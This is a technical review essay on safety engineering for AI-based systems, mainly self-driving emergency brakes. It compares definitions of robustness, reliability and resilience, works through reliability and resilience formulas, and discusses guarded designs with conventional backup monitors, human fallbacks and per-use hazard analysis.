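Holmes and Kannan connect these general properties to design decisions using a tool from decision analysis, the study of how people choose between options when they have several goals. The tool separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which are only useful for achieving something else.

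The first of the two diagrams starts with the fundamental objective of keeping self-driving cars safe. Moving down the diagram shows which aspects of an objective are important, and moving up shows why the objective is important. The four objectives directly below safety are preventing accidents, manoeuvring safely, keeping the vehicle in working order, and complying with laws and ethical standards. One branch leads from preventing accidents to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other road users, and from there to recognising pedestrians accurately and in time.

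The second diagram shows how to achieve one of the lower objectives, a robust system for detecting and avoiding obstacles. The methods include better sensors, faster data processing, redundant sensors, path planning that adjusts as the car moves, and fail-safe mechanisms for emergencies. Holmes and Kannan use colours to show whether robustness, reliability, resilience or some combination of them would improve an objective.

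A design team could use these diagrams to justify a purchase. If a manager asks why the car needs a second camera, the engineers can trace its purpose up through obstacle detection and collision avoidance to pedestrian safety. The team might also notice that all its planned improvements serve reliability and none serve resilience.

The diagrams are less helpful when objectives conflict. Suppose the team adds a second pedestrian detector and lets either one apply the brakes. The car will miss fewer pedestrians, but it will also brake for both detectors' false alarms. If each raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours and the alarms rarely coincide, the car will brake unnecessarily about twice in 10,000 hours, which makes a rear-end collision more likely. The diagrams include each objective but don't weight them, so the team has to decide separately how many unnecessary stops it will accept to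 avoid one missed pedestrian.

### R3+ and the separation from safety

A year later, Holmes and Kannan (2024) revised the approach in *Navigating Uncertainty*, a second set of workshop slides. The slides begin with an incident in which people interfered with a dozen robotaxis run by the company Cruise. The cars stalled and blocked traffic. The revised approach adds a fourth property, antifragility, which means that a system improves under stress. An emergency brake would be antifragile if the manufacturer used pictures from each near miss to improve the next version of the detector. Holmes and Kannan call the four properties R3+.

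They also try to replace verbal definitions with mathematical ones, built on set theory. They describe what a system does as a function f that turns inputs over time, i(t), under conditions C, into outputs over time, o(t):

f(i(t), C) = o(t).

For the emergency brake, i(t) is the stream of pictures and speed readings, C might be rain or darkness, and o(t) is the series of braking commands. The function is robust if it keeps producing the expected commands while the inputs and conditions vary within the operational domain.

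This is enough for a closed system, which doesn't interact with anything outside it. For an open system, such as a car among pedestrians and other cars, Holmes and Kannan also require the system as a whole to achieve its desired outcomes despite those interactions. A brake that sends the right commands on an icy road would meet the first requirement but might not meet the second.

The notation requires a team to state which inputs, conditions and outcomes it means, which would at least remove the confusion between a broken camera and an unfamiliar costume. But it sets no limit on how far the outputs may deviate and gives no number for comparing two systems. Two engineers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in the rain is robust. Holmes and Kannan list a fundamental safety metric as future work.

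They go too far in claiming that set theory guarantees a complete description of the problem because it formally defines all the relevant elements. Mathematics can show that two requirements in a set contradict each other, but a hazard gets into the set only if somebody thinks of it.

The other definitions remain informal. Holmes and Kannan connect reliability with consistent outputs over time, resilience with returning to a stable state after a disturbance, and antifragility with lasting changes to the system. They promise formal definitions of all three in a journal paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

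The most important change is to the definition of safety. In 2023 Holmes and Kannan described safety as including robustness, reliability and resilience. In 2024 they defined it separately, as operation within the intended context without harm or unacceptable losses, and accepted Leveson's point that reliable components do not make a system safe. Safety now concerns outcomes, while the other properties concern performance and recovery. They want to use the formal definitions to find out whether having all the R3+ properties amounts to being safe.

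The paper's own robotaxi example shows why the distinction matters. In it, a robust robotaxi would keep going without accidents or delays when people interfere with it. But if somebody stands in front of the car, the safe response is to stop, which causes a delay. A company that measured robustness by how rarely its cars stall would have a reason to make them less likely to stop.

### Reliability before release, resilience after it

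Holmes and Kannan offer definitions but few numbers. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same problem from reliability engineering, a field with many formulas. It lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, among the policies that make such measurements urgent.

Their framework divides the work by time. Before release, engineers use reliability methods to prevent failures. After release, they use resilience methods to keep the system going and restore it when it fails. Mishra and colleagues apply both to five subsystems:

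| Subsystem | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check that the data are complete and valid | Watch for changes in incoming data |
| Model | Test robustness | Respond to attacks and poisoned data |
| Computing | Plan capacity and test under load | Handle outages and add capacity |
| Code | Debug and review | Patch |
| People | Analyse likely errors by developers | Respond to misuse and biased judgement by users |

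This framework does not cover robustness separately. Robustness appears mainly as something to test in the model before release, so a team that followed the framework would treat it as part of reliability.

Mishra and colleagues call AI systems "better than new" repairable systems because developers expect each version of a model to outperform the last, whereas a repaired valve is at best as good as a new one. This is their aim, but retraining can also make a detector worse, and the framework's list of possible recoveries includes one that leaves the system worse than before.

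They also adapt the bathtub curve, a standard picture of how failure rates change with age. The rate starts high because of design and manufacturing mistakes, settles at a low level of random failures, then rises as parts wear out. For AI, labelling errors might cause the early failures, and the late ones might occur because the model no longer fits its surroundings.

The bathtub curve is less convincing when Mishra and colleagues use the Tempe crash as an example of a random failure. The pedestrian's arrival was random, but the software followed its rules and would have responded the same way to anyone else it kept reclassifying. The crash therefore belongs with the curve's early failures, which engineers can remove by correcting the design. Calling it random suggests that they should accept some such crashes.

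### From five reliabilities to one

The basic formula gives the probability that a system runs for a time t without failing. If T is the time of the first failure, then

R(t) = P(T > t).

With a constant failure rate λ, reliability over time t is R(t) = e^(−λt). The hypothetical pedestrian detector has a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, so its reliability over 10,000 hours is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99.

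To get the reliability of the whole system, Mishra and colleagues multiply the five subsystems:

R(system) = R(data) × R(model) × R(computing) × R(software) × R(human).

If a system needs all five of its subsystems to work, and each fails independently in one period out of a hundred, the system's reliability is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. It therefore fails in about one period out of twenty.

The formula assumes that the subsystems fail independently, and Mishra and colleagues say that this assumption needs more thought for closely integrated systems. It makes little difference in this example. If no two failures coincide, the probabilities of failure add up to 0.05 and the reliability is 0.95. If a single cause produces every failure, all five subsystems fail together and the reliability is 0.99. The true figure lies between these limits, and assuming independence gives a result near the lower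 one. For the two redundant cameras, however, the same assumption made the system look far too reliable.

The independence assumption matters more when the subsystems are less reliable. Multiplying the reliabilities of five subsystems at 0.8 each gives about 0.33, but without the assumption, the system's reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the whole system fails if any of the five subsystems fails. That assumption fits a developer who introduces a bug better than a driver who brakes when the software does not. Suppose the automatic brake responds to 95 percent of pedestrians, and an attentive driver catches nine in ten of those it misses. Together they respond to 99.5 percent. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.9 gives 85.5 percent, which wrongly implies that adding a driver makes the car less safe. Engineers need a fault tree with an AND gate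 to represent the driver properly, and Mishra and colleagues do recommend drawing fault trees during design.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Mishra and colleagues define it as any deviation from expected performance. Suppose the detector misses one frame in ten, and 10,000 hours of driving include ten encounters with pedestrians, each lasting ten frames. If every missed frame is a failure and the misses are independent, the detector's reliability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If only a missed pedestrian counts, the same detector's reliability could still be 0.99. A reliability figure for an AI component therefore means little without the definition of failure behind it.

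Two of their simpler measures avoid some of these difficulties. One is the probability of failure on demand, which is the number of times a component fails when needed divided by the number of times it is needed. It suits an emergency brake, which isn't needed on most journeys. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, however often people step into the road.

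The mean time to data drift is the average time until incoming data differ significantly from the training data. If a carmaker's monitoring found such changes 8, 14 and 11 months after three successive releases, the average would be 11 months, and the company could plan to review the detector a little before then. This average doesn't measure whether the detector has become worse. New paint colours on cars may change the pictures without affecting pedestrian detection. A rare new kind of wheelchair may matter a great deal even if it hardly changes the statistics.

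### Measuring recovery

For resilience, Mishra and colleagues adapt a formula from work on buildings and infrastructure. It divides a period into normal operation, failure and recovery:

Resilience = (Tᵢ + F × ΔT_f + R × ΔT_r) / (Tᵢ + ΔT_f + ΔT_r).

Tᵢ is the time before the incident, ΔT_f is how long the failure lasts and ΔT_r is how long recovery takes. F and R are the shares of normal performance that the system maintains during failure and recovery. (This R is not the reliability R(t) from the previous formulas.)

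Suppose an emergency brake works normally for 90 days. A software fault then halves its performance for 4 days, and over the next 6 days it runs at an average of 80 percent while the manufacturer repairs it. The resilience is

(90 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × 6) / 100 = 0.968.

If the same fault occurs after 990 days instead of 90, the result rises to 0.9968. The brake withstood the fault no better and recovered no faster, but it ran longer before the fault occurred, which most engineers would call reliability. Teams that want to compare how well two systems recover should therefore use the same period for both, or leave out the time before the incident.

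The formula also doesn't show how the performance was lost. A brake that is completely off for 3.2 days in 100 and works perfectly otherwise also scores 0.968. Which brake is more dangerous depends on whether the driver knows about the fault. A driver who sees a warning that the brake is off may take more care, but a driver whose brake has become half as good without warning will probably go on trusting it.

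The calculation accounts for harm only if the team includes it in its measure of performance. Suppose the team measures the share of time the brake is available. In thick fog, one brake switches itself off, warns the driver and limits the car's speed. Another stays on but fails to brake for half the pedestrians. The second brake scores higher because it was available throughout. If the team instead measures the share of pedestrians for whom the car stops in time, the first brake may well score higher.

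Mishra and colleagues also propose an AI Resilience Index:

AI Resilience Index = recovery rate / frequency of failures.

The recovery rate is described as how quickly the system returns to normal. If that means one divided by the average recovery time in hours, a system that fails 10 times a year and takes an hour to recover scores 1/10, or 0.1. A system that fails half as often but takes twice as long to recover gets the same score, 0.5/5.

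This happens because the index measures downtime. Both systems are down for 10 hours a year, and any other system with 10 hours of downtime would score the same. That may be a fair comparison for an online translation service, but it clearly isn't for an aircraft's flight controls. An aircraft could survive a thousand interruptions of a tenth of a second each, but a single interruption of 100 seconds could destroy it.

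### OpenAI's service record in 2024

Mishra and colleagues tried their framework on the incidents that OpenAI reported on its public status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024, assigning them to the five subsystems. Of about 90 failure events, 42 were in code and software, 23 in computing, 14 in the model, 7 in data and 4 in human support.

ChatGPT's own code and software had 17 events in 173 days, or about one every ten days. (The published failure rate of 9.8 per day must mean 9.8 per 100 days.) The most common cause, with seven events, was a surge in demand that overloaded the service. Mishra and colleagues scored each cause by multiplying its FMEA ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Surges ranked first with a score of 252. The next group of causes, with one event each, scored 36, so the sevenfold difference in scores came entirely from the number of events.

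ChatGPT's average recovery time is listed as 0 days, presumably because most outages lasted only hours and the figure was rounded to whole days. Nobody can calculate the AI Resilience Index from the published figures, because the recovery rate would require dividing by zero. Reporting recovery time in hours would have allowed a direct test of the index.

The failure rate started high and then levelled off, which Mishra and colleagues compare to the early part of the bathtub curve. They call the labels on their graph purely suggestive, and this caution is justified because ChatGPT had been public for about a year and a half when the sample began. These weren't the early failures of a new product, although new features may have caused some of them.

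The study usefully shows that a team can collect such data and find the weakest part of a service, but it provides little evidence about safety. A status page records outages and malfunctions that the company noticed and chose to publish. If ChatGPT gave a user dangerous medical advice on a day without an outage, that day would count as normal operation, even though Mishra and colleagues include harmful outputs in their definition of failure. The data are also more than two years old, so they don't show how often the service fails now.

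### Recovery or continued adaptation

The formulas above measure a return to normal performance, but engineers also use "resilience" for several other things. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Jackson and Cureton in an online reference work for systems engineers, mentions one expert who counted well over 100 definitions. Some people include only what a system does after something has gone wrong. A working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering prefers a broader definition, the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity, which includes avoiding trouble. A car that checks the forecast and takes a route without snow is being resilient under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

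The same confusion exists in power engineering. *Electric Grid Resilience and Reliability*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, notes that power engineers have a standard for reliability, while most definitions of grid resilience are improvised. Some differ from reliability only in the size and frequency of the events they cover.

Researchers also disagree about how resilience relates to robustness. Brtis and colleagues treat robustness as one of many means to resilience. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) similarly lists it as an attribute of resilience, alongside adaptability and flexibility. Under these definitions, R3 partly counts robustness twice. *Disentangling Resilience From Robustness*, an article on control systems, instead treats the two as distinct and describes trade-offs between them.

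For example, a car that always drives as if the road were icy is robust against ice but slow all year. A car that slows down only when it detects ice is faster on most days, but it depends on detecting the ice in time. The National Academies see a similar problem in machine learning, where a single model built to withstand every change in its data may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They suggest research on combining robustness with adaptation, such as by switching between several models. In the car, this would improve performance but add a component that could choose the wrong model.

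Resilience engineering, a field that grew out of the study of accidents and of people at work, puts the most emphasis on adaptation. Campean and colleagues quote a widely used definition by Erik Hollnagel and colleagues, in which resilience is a system's ability to adjust how it functions before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it can keep operating in expected and unexpected conditions. David Woods, another researcher in this field, writes of sustained adaptability. In their view, a system that returns to its old state after each disturbance may still be at risk, because its surroundings may have changed.

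Suppose the emergency brake recovers within a minute from every camera fault for ten years, but never learns to recognise the electric scooters that have become common in that time. It would do well on both of Mishra and colleagues' measures if its performance score covered only faults, but by Hollnagel's definition it would have failed to adjust. Mishra and colleagues recognise the need to adjust, since they expect AI systems to improve after disruptions, but the AI Resilience Index has no term for it.

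Campean and colleagues add a practical reason to look beyond single disruptions. A family that buys a self-driving car for the school run needs it to work all school year. The hardware wears over that time, and the researchers report that AI components currently handle uncertainty in their surroundings better than uncertainty about the state of their own sensors. A pedestrian detector may handle fog but not a camera that has slowly gone out of focus.

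Resilience by design means building in resistance to disturbances that engineers can quantify, while resilience by reaction means recovering quickly while the system is running. The two depend on each other. For example, a car can switch to radar when its camera fails only if somebody fitted the radar and wrote the rule for switching.

The US military is trying to make the broader idea testable. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2026) describes a project led by Emma Meno at Virginia Tech, which defines operational resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover or adapt when something threatens a critical function. The researchers derived eight kinds of requirement. For the emergency brake, they might look like this:

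1. Degradation detection: the manufacturer notices that the cars are missing more pedestrians.
2. Root cause attribution: its engineers trace the change to new electric scooters.
3. Response: the cars slow down where scooters are common.
4. Evaluation: the engineers check whether this helps.
5. Operator confidence: drivers know how far they can trust the brake in the meantime.
6. Operator readiness: drivers are prepared to brake for themselves.
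7. Execution assurance: the manufacturer confirms that every car has received the change.
8. Retesting: the engineers test the repaired detector before release.

This list is more useful to a test team than a single resilience score, because each item can fail separately and someone can be responsible for it. It also starts with detection, which Holmes and Kannan's definition of resilience assumes. Evidence that it works is limited so far. In a simulated minefield, a strategy based on the framework hit fewer mines than a degraded model. Almost any sensible response should improve on a degraded model that nobody corrects, so a comparison with another recovery method would be more informative.

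The last requirement, retesting, matters most for systems that keep adapting. The scooter update was also an adaptation to changed surroundings, but the hurried team released it without validation, and it made the brake worse at detecting wheelchair users.

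## The case for guarding the AI component with other parts of the system

The update that left the emergency brake worse at detecting wheelchair users would matter less if another part of the car could stop it in time. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for designing AI-based systems this way. It holds that nobody can currently understand a learned component well enough to justify much confidence in it, so safety should rest on simpler parts that engineers can verify and on an explicit argument that those parts are enough.

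### Assurance and dependability

Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that a system will cause some harm very rarely or never. A team taking what they call the trustworthiness perspective would try to assure the pedestrian detector itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Under the dependability perspective, the team changes the design until the claim no longer depends on the detector.

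They describe a spectrum between the two, and a team's place on it depends on how much credit the team gives the learned component in its safety argument. At the strict end, the team gives it none, much as engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin.

Engineers can deal with faults by trying to leave none in the system, by catching errors before they do harm, or by making the system fail safely and recover. Aircraft software relies mainly on the first strategy, which requires a nearly complete understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components, so they rely mainly on catching errors. They turn to recovery where society can accept some failures.

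### A guarded emergency brake

Suppose the car has a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. A guarded emergency brake could then work as follows:

1. The learned function marks pedestrians in the camera's pictures, predicts where they are going and brakes early and gently.
2. A monitor, written as ordinary software, reads the radar and the car's speed many times a second. It checks one safety condition: the distance to the nearest object ahead must exceed the car's stopping distance.
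3. If the condition no longer holds, a switch cuts off the learned function's commands and hands the brakes to a fallback.
4. The fallback brakes as hard as possible until the car stops.

For a stationary object, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes respond and a the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it is about 15 metres.

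The monitor doesn't need to recognize pedestrians by their appearance. Someone in an inflatable costume may confuse the detector, but the radar would probably still register the person inside. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's deactivated emergency brake could have been such a backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an even simpler case, a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise other road users.

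### What the monitor has to observe

A monitor has to measure every quantity in its safety condition while there is still time to act, and it has to check whether its commands work. Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, recall that during the Three Mile Island accident a relief valve stayed open after receiving a command to close. The control room display misled the operators because it showed the command and not the valve's position. Similarly, a brake monitor that recorded its own command but not the car's deceleration could fail to detect that the car was not slowing on ice.

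Perception is the harder problem. "Keep one metre away from every pedestrian" is a reasonable safety condition, but a monitor can check it only if it has accurate information about which objects are pedestrians. If that information comes from the detector and the detector misses someone, the monitor can report that the condition is met even when the car is too close to that person. Bloomfield and Rushby find this weakness in several published safety layers for self-driving cars, which check the planned manoeuvre against the same representation of the road that the main system used to plan it.

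The table applies their comparison of designs to the emergency brake.

| What checks the detector | What happens when it misses a pedestrian | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The car does not brake | None |
| A monitor that uses the detector's output | The monitor finds nobody either, and the car does not brake | None, even if engineers have verified the monitor |
| A monitor that uses the combined output of two different learned detectors | The car brakes if the second detector finds the pedestrian | Weak |
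| A conventional backup with its own radar | The backup brakes late and hard | Strong, for the collisions it covers |
| The combined detectors and the radar backup | The car usually brakes early, and the backup acts if both detectors miss | Strong, with fewer emergency stops |

### Layers of defence

The conventional backup covers only objects straight ahead, whereas a US study sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite tests in which existing emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions, and they add that some of those brakes use learned perception themselves. A backup that triggers too easily causes abrupt stops, so a self-driving car would have to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger it.

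They therefore recommend several layers, like those of a nuclear power station. The station's control system runs the plant. A limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe bounds without stopping it. A shutdown system, which engineers verify most strictly, stops the reactor if the other two aren't enough. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its main benefit is to make expensive emergency shutdowns rare.

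In a self-driving car, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would register an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A middle layer, which uses learned perception but treats every unidentified object with caution, could change lanes earlier. If the middle layer makes a mistake, the backup can still brake.

The car could also carry several backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. It would then need a component to select the right backup, and engineers would have to verify that component too.

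Hugues and Cancila object that many products have neither the space nor the budget for redundant and diverse parts. The maker of a household robot, for example, cannot spend years on a design as a nuclear operator can. They also point out that a fault detector can raise false alarms, and the system may then overreact. They suggest aiming for sufficient resilience where full safety engineering is too expensive.

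That describes the budget accurately, but it doesn't show that the cheaper robot is safe around people. Their example of a robot from the French research organisation CEA is more encouraging. Its lower layers handle safety-related control without AI, and the learned functions sit above them. This separation costs less than duplicating everything.

### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose the learned function and the radar backup each fail to stop the car for 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

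10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability becomes

0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 10,000. The first term covers the shared cause and makes up more than 99 percent of the total.

The earlier fleet of a million cars missed 365 pedestrians a year without a backup. With the backup, it would miss about one every three years if the failures were independent, but about 37 a year if a tenth of them shared a cause.

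Separating the two channels would help more than adding a third with the same weakness, which would barely help. If only 1 failure in 100 had a shared cause, both channels would fail together about once in 91,000 demands. Engineers would have to make each channel ten times more reliable to get a similar result without separating them.

Some shared causes are easy to find, such as the brake actuator that both channels use and the speed sensor they may share. Others come from the situation, such as heavy rain that degrades both the camera and the radar. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a pedestrian whom another car throws under a robotaxi. Two separately developed detectors would probably both lack such a case in their training data.

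They say that nobody can feasibly validate independence to the level that the multiplication requires, although testing can support modest confidence in it. They therefore count on learned layers only to reduce the number of demands on the backup, and base the main safety claim on the backup alone. On that basis, a backup that fails once in 1,000 demands supports a claim of no better than 365 missed pedestrians a year. To claim 37, the team would need a backup that fails once in 10,000 demands. The team would also have to test the backup on the pedestrians that the detector tends to miss, since they may be harder for the radar to detect as well.

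### An assurance case for the backup

The team now has to justify its claim about the backup. Several safety standards call for an assurance case, which sets out claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The main claim might be that, at up to 30 mph, the backup stops the car before it reaches a person standing in its path. The full claim would also state how often the backup may fail to do this, say once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and how confident the team is in that figure. A team that is 95 percent confident in each such claim should expect about one in twenty to be wrong.

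The argument is that the car will stop in time if the radar, the monitor and the brakes all work. The table gives a supporting claim for each, with invented evidence and a doubt a reviewer might raise.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar reports a person at 25 metres or more | It did so in every track test with a dummy | All the dummies were the size of adults | Repeat the tests with child-sized dummies |
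| The monitor commands full braking before the distance falls below the stopping distance | A mathematical proof about the program | The calculation assumes a dry road | Assume a deceleration of 5 m/s², which gives 22 metres and is still within the radar's range |
| The brakes respond within 0.3 seconds | The supplier's tests and a pressure test at every start | Brakes wear between services | Accept the remaining risk and record response times in use |

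Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The team must either refute it with further argument and evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

A doubt can also lead the team to change the claim. Suppose the new tests show that the radar reports a child at only 18 metres. The car needs 22 metres to stop from 30 mph on a wet road, so the claim is false for children. The team can lower the speed in the claim to 25 mph, from which the car needs about 16 metres to stop, or fit a better radar.

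Another reviewer might challenge the reasoning. Even with all three supporting claims true, the car could still hit someone if the learned function could override the fallback. The argument therefore needs a fourth claim, that the switch always gives the fallback priority. Bloomfield and Rushby want the supporting claims to logically imply the main one because this requirement exposes such gaps.

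They also distinguish what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. The track tests showed that the radar detects dummies, but the team wants to know whether it detects people. If the dummies have metal frames, a radar that misses real people might still pass, so the result should add little confidence that the radar detects people.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case finished when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the verdict. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, replies that a logically complete argument is impossible because these cars operate in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer, which helps only with gaps the team knows about, is that the argument can still be complete if the team states what it does not know and then monitors those points or accepts the risk.

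Monitoring can reveal some of the others, possibly before anyone gets hurt. If the team predicted that the backup would act once in 10,000 hours and it acts once in 2,000, something in the argument is wrong.

### Where AI assurance can go wrong

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways an entire assurance effort can fail. A team may address the wrong risks, often because it has drawn the system's boundary around the algorithm. For the emergency brake, it might study the detector thoroughly but ignore the service that sends updates to the cars. It may also concentrate on catastrophes and overlook small harms that become intolerable when millions of people use the product.

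The methods may also be too weak for the risk. Developers of advanced AI often rely on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and on further training to correct what they find. Bloomfield and Rushby compare adjusting the model this way to a fox guarding the henhouse. They argue that companies cannot reach the failure rates aviation demands, which are orders of magnitude lower than those of everyday software, by applying everyday methods more diligently.

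Finally, the team may fail to explain its conclusions. Users need to know why the team considers the system safe and under what conditions. A driver who doesn't know that the backup's guarantee ends at 25 mph may rely on it at 40 mph.

The paper grew out of a UK government conference in November 2024, where Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The history of aircraft and nuclear plants supports their criticism. They report no trials of guarded AI-based systems, so the size of the benefit there remains uncertain.

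### Tasks without a simple safe condition

A car can stop and a reactor can shut down, but many AI systems have no comparable safe state. Nobody can write a short formula for safe medical advice. A language model asked to rewrite an essay may be helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist, and a monitor that has only the text cannot distinguish the two. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection to monitors. They conclude that monitors based on general principles, such as ethical rules, can offer only weak assurance, because applying the principles requires an accurate understanding of the situation.

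One way to guard an AI component is to check its output, regardless of how the AI produced it. If a model proposes a train timetable, a conventional program can verify that no train is in two places at once. If a model writes software, engineers can run analysis tools on the code. This works when checking an answer is easier than finding it and the checking tool can handle the kind of answer the model gives. For example, a simulator built for symmetrical aircraft may be useless for checking an asymmetrical design.

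A system that makes decisions about people can check its model by running it again with one detail changed. A bank, for example, could resubmit a loan application with a different race or gender and reject the decision if it changes. This catches one kind of unfairness, but the model may still use postcode as a proxy for race.

Designers can also narrow the task, since a system that only gives medical advice doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons. Many uses need less assurance than an aircraft does. Where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, a second model and a good statistical test may be enough. These replies cover a lot of ordinary software, but they are weakest for tasks such as medical advice, where errors can be serious and no conventional program can recognise a good answer.

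### People as the fallback

Where no program can check the result, companies often ask a person to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend to either ignore automation or trust it completely. An article by Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber in INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026) examines how the division of work between people and a brittle AI component affects the result.

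The researchers simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, in which a person, a model or some combination of the two judged whether each road was clear. They combined seven ways of dividing that task with three ways of choosing a route, which gave 21 designs, and ran each test environment 5,000 times. They assumed that the model's accuracy varied more with the terrain than the person's did, and that after every decision the person became slightly less accurate and more willing to defer to the model.

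As the maps grew, risk increased most in the designs where people did all the classifying or approved the model's answers. Replacing mixed terrain with a single type especially affected the design in which people approved the model's answers and the one in which the model handed over low-confidence cases. Designs in which people classified first coped best with this change, but they were not always the fastest or safest, and no design was best under all conditions.

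These results depend heavily on the assumed accuracies and rate of fatigue, so the simulation cannot show which design would work in a real minefield. It does show that a human check can get worse while the equipment stays the same. The INCOSE simulation also made the favorable assumptions that the model's confidence always matched its accuracy and that a person was always available.

Real fleets cannot count on their cars needing help at different times. Waymo's robotaxis can ask remote staff for help, and there are fewer staff than cars because few cars normally need help at once. That assumption failed in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of the cars. If each of a company's 1,000 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, an average of ten need it at any moment. If a power cut stops 300 of them together, the company immediately needs thirty times as many people.

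## Can hazards be identified when an AI system has no fixed purpose?

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco had a known job, as does an emergency brake. Engineers can say what the brake is for, on which roads it should work and whom it could hurt there. Hazard analysis starts from this kind of information, which engineers don't have for a general-purpose language model. The same model may write a wedding speech and summarise a patient's notes. As an agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, it may also run experiments on a company's computers.

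An analyst who knows only the model cannot tell whether an omission is a hazard, because a missing sentence that is harmless in the speech could be fatal in the notes. Some engineers would therefore analyse each use separately, while others would study the people and equipment around the model.

AI companies have tended to sort hazards by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, as subjects for research. This approach works without a list of uses, but it doesn't show how a capability would lead to harm in a particular setting. A risk also has to be measurable to be tracked, so a plausible and severe danger may stay on the research list if nobody has a good test for it.

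### Khlaaf's objection to borrowed terms

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks AI developers took the word "safety" from engineering without adopting the methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objects most strongly to treating safety as alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She says alignment is a requirement in engineering terms, because it states what people want the system to do. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm from a system that does exactly what its owners want.

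In her example, an automated car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car that always reaches the correct lane by cutting people off meets the first requirement but not the second.

Khlaaf is right that good intentions don't replace a hazard analysis, but she goes too far when she says that alignment should not count as part of safety. A model can hurt people by ignoring its instructions, and her own definition of safety covers harm from failing to meet an intent as well as harm from meeting it.

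"Red teaming" is another borrowed term. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI red teaming can uncover harms, but it doesn't test whether the developer would notice a real incident.

Like Leveson, Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for finding the hazards of AI-based systems, because engineers developed these methods for parts that fail at random. She prefers methods that examine the whole system, but sees two obstacles to using those as well.

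One problem is that nobody knows how to set a tolerable risk. To use invented figures, suppose a model gets 1 in 100,000 questions seriously wrong and receives 100 million questions a day. It makes 1,000 serious errors a day. If 1 percent of the questions are medical and the error rate is the same for every subject, 10 of those errors are medical. If 10 percent are medical, 100 are. A developer who doesn't know how people use the model can't estimate how much harm the errors do, let alone judge whether it is acceptable. Khlaaf adds that some failures are new kinds of ethical harm, which engineers have no established way to quantify.

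The other obstacle is verification. Techniques for verifying conventional software assume that its design determines what it does, but a learned model's design determines only how it learns.

### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational domain for general-purpose models, one application at a time. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

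She divides the domain into five categories. A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters might fill them in like this.

| Category | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Application | Letters in English for adult patients leaving hospital |
| People | Doctors who sign the letters; patients and family doctors who rely on them |
| Route by which harm could arise | Notes that go into the model; the screen on which the doctor reads the draft |
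| Protected characteristics | Age, disability and language, among others |
| Assets | Confidential medical records |

The analysts then look for hazards in combinations of the answers. For example, they might combine language with the incoming notes and consider a patient whose allergy appears only in a letter from a foreign clinic. The model could leave the allergy out of its draft, and a busy doctor could sign it. To prevent this, the hospital could have a conventional program copy the allergy list into every letter and require staff to add allergies from foreign records to that list.

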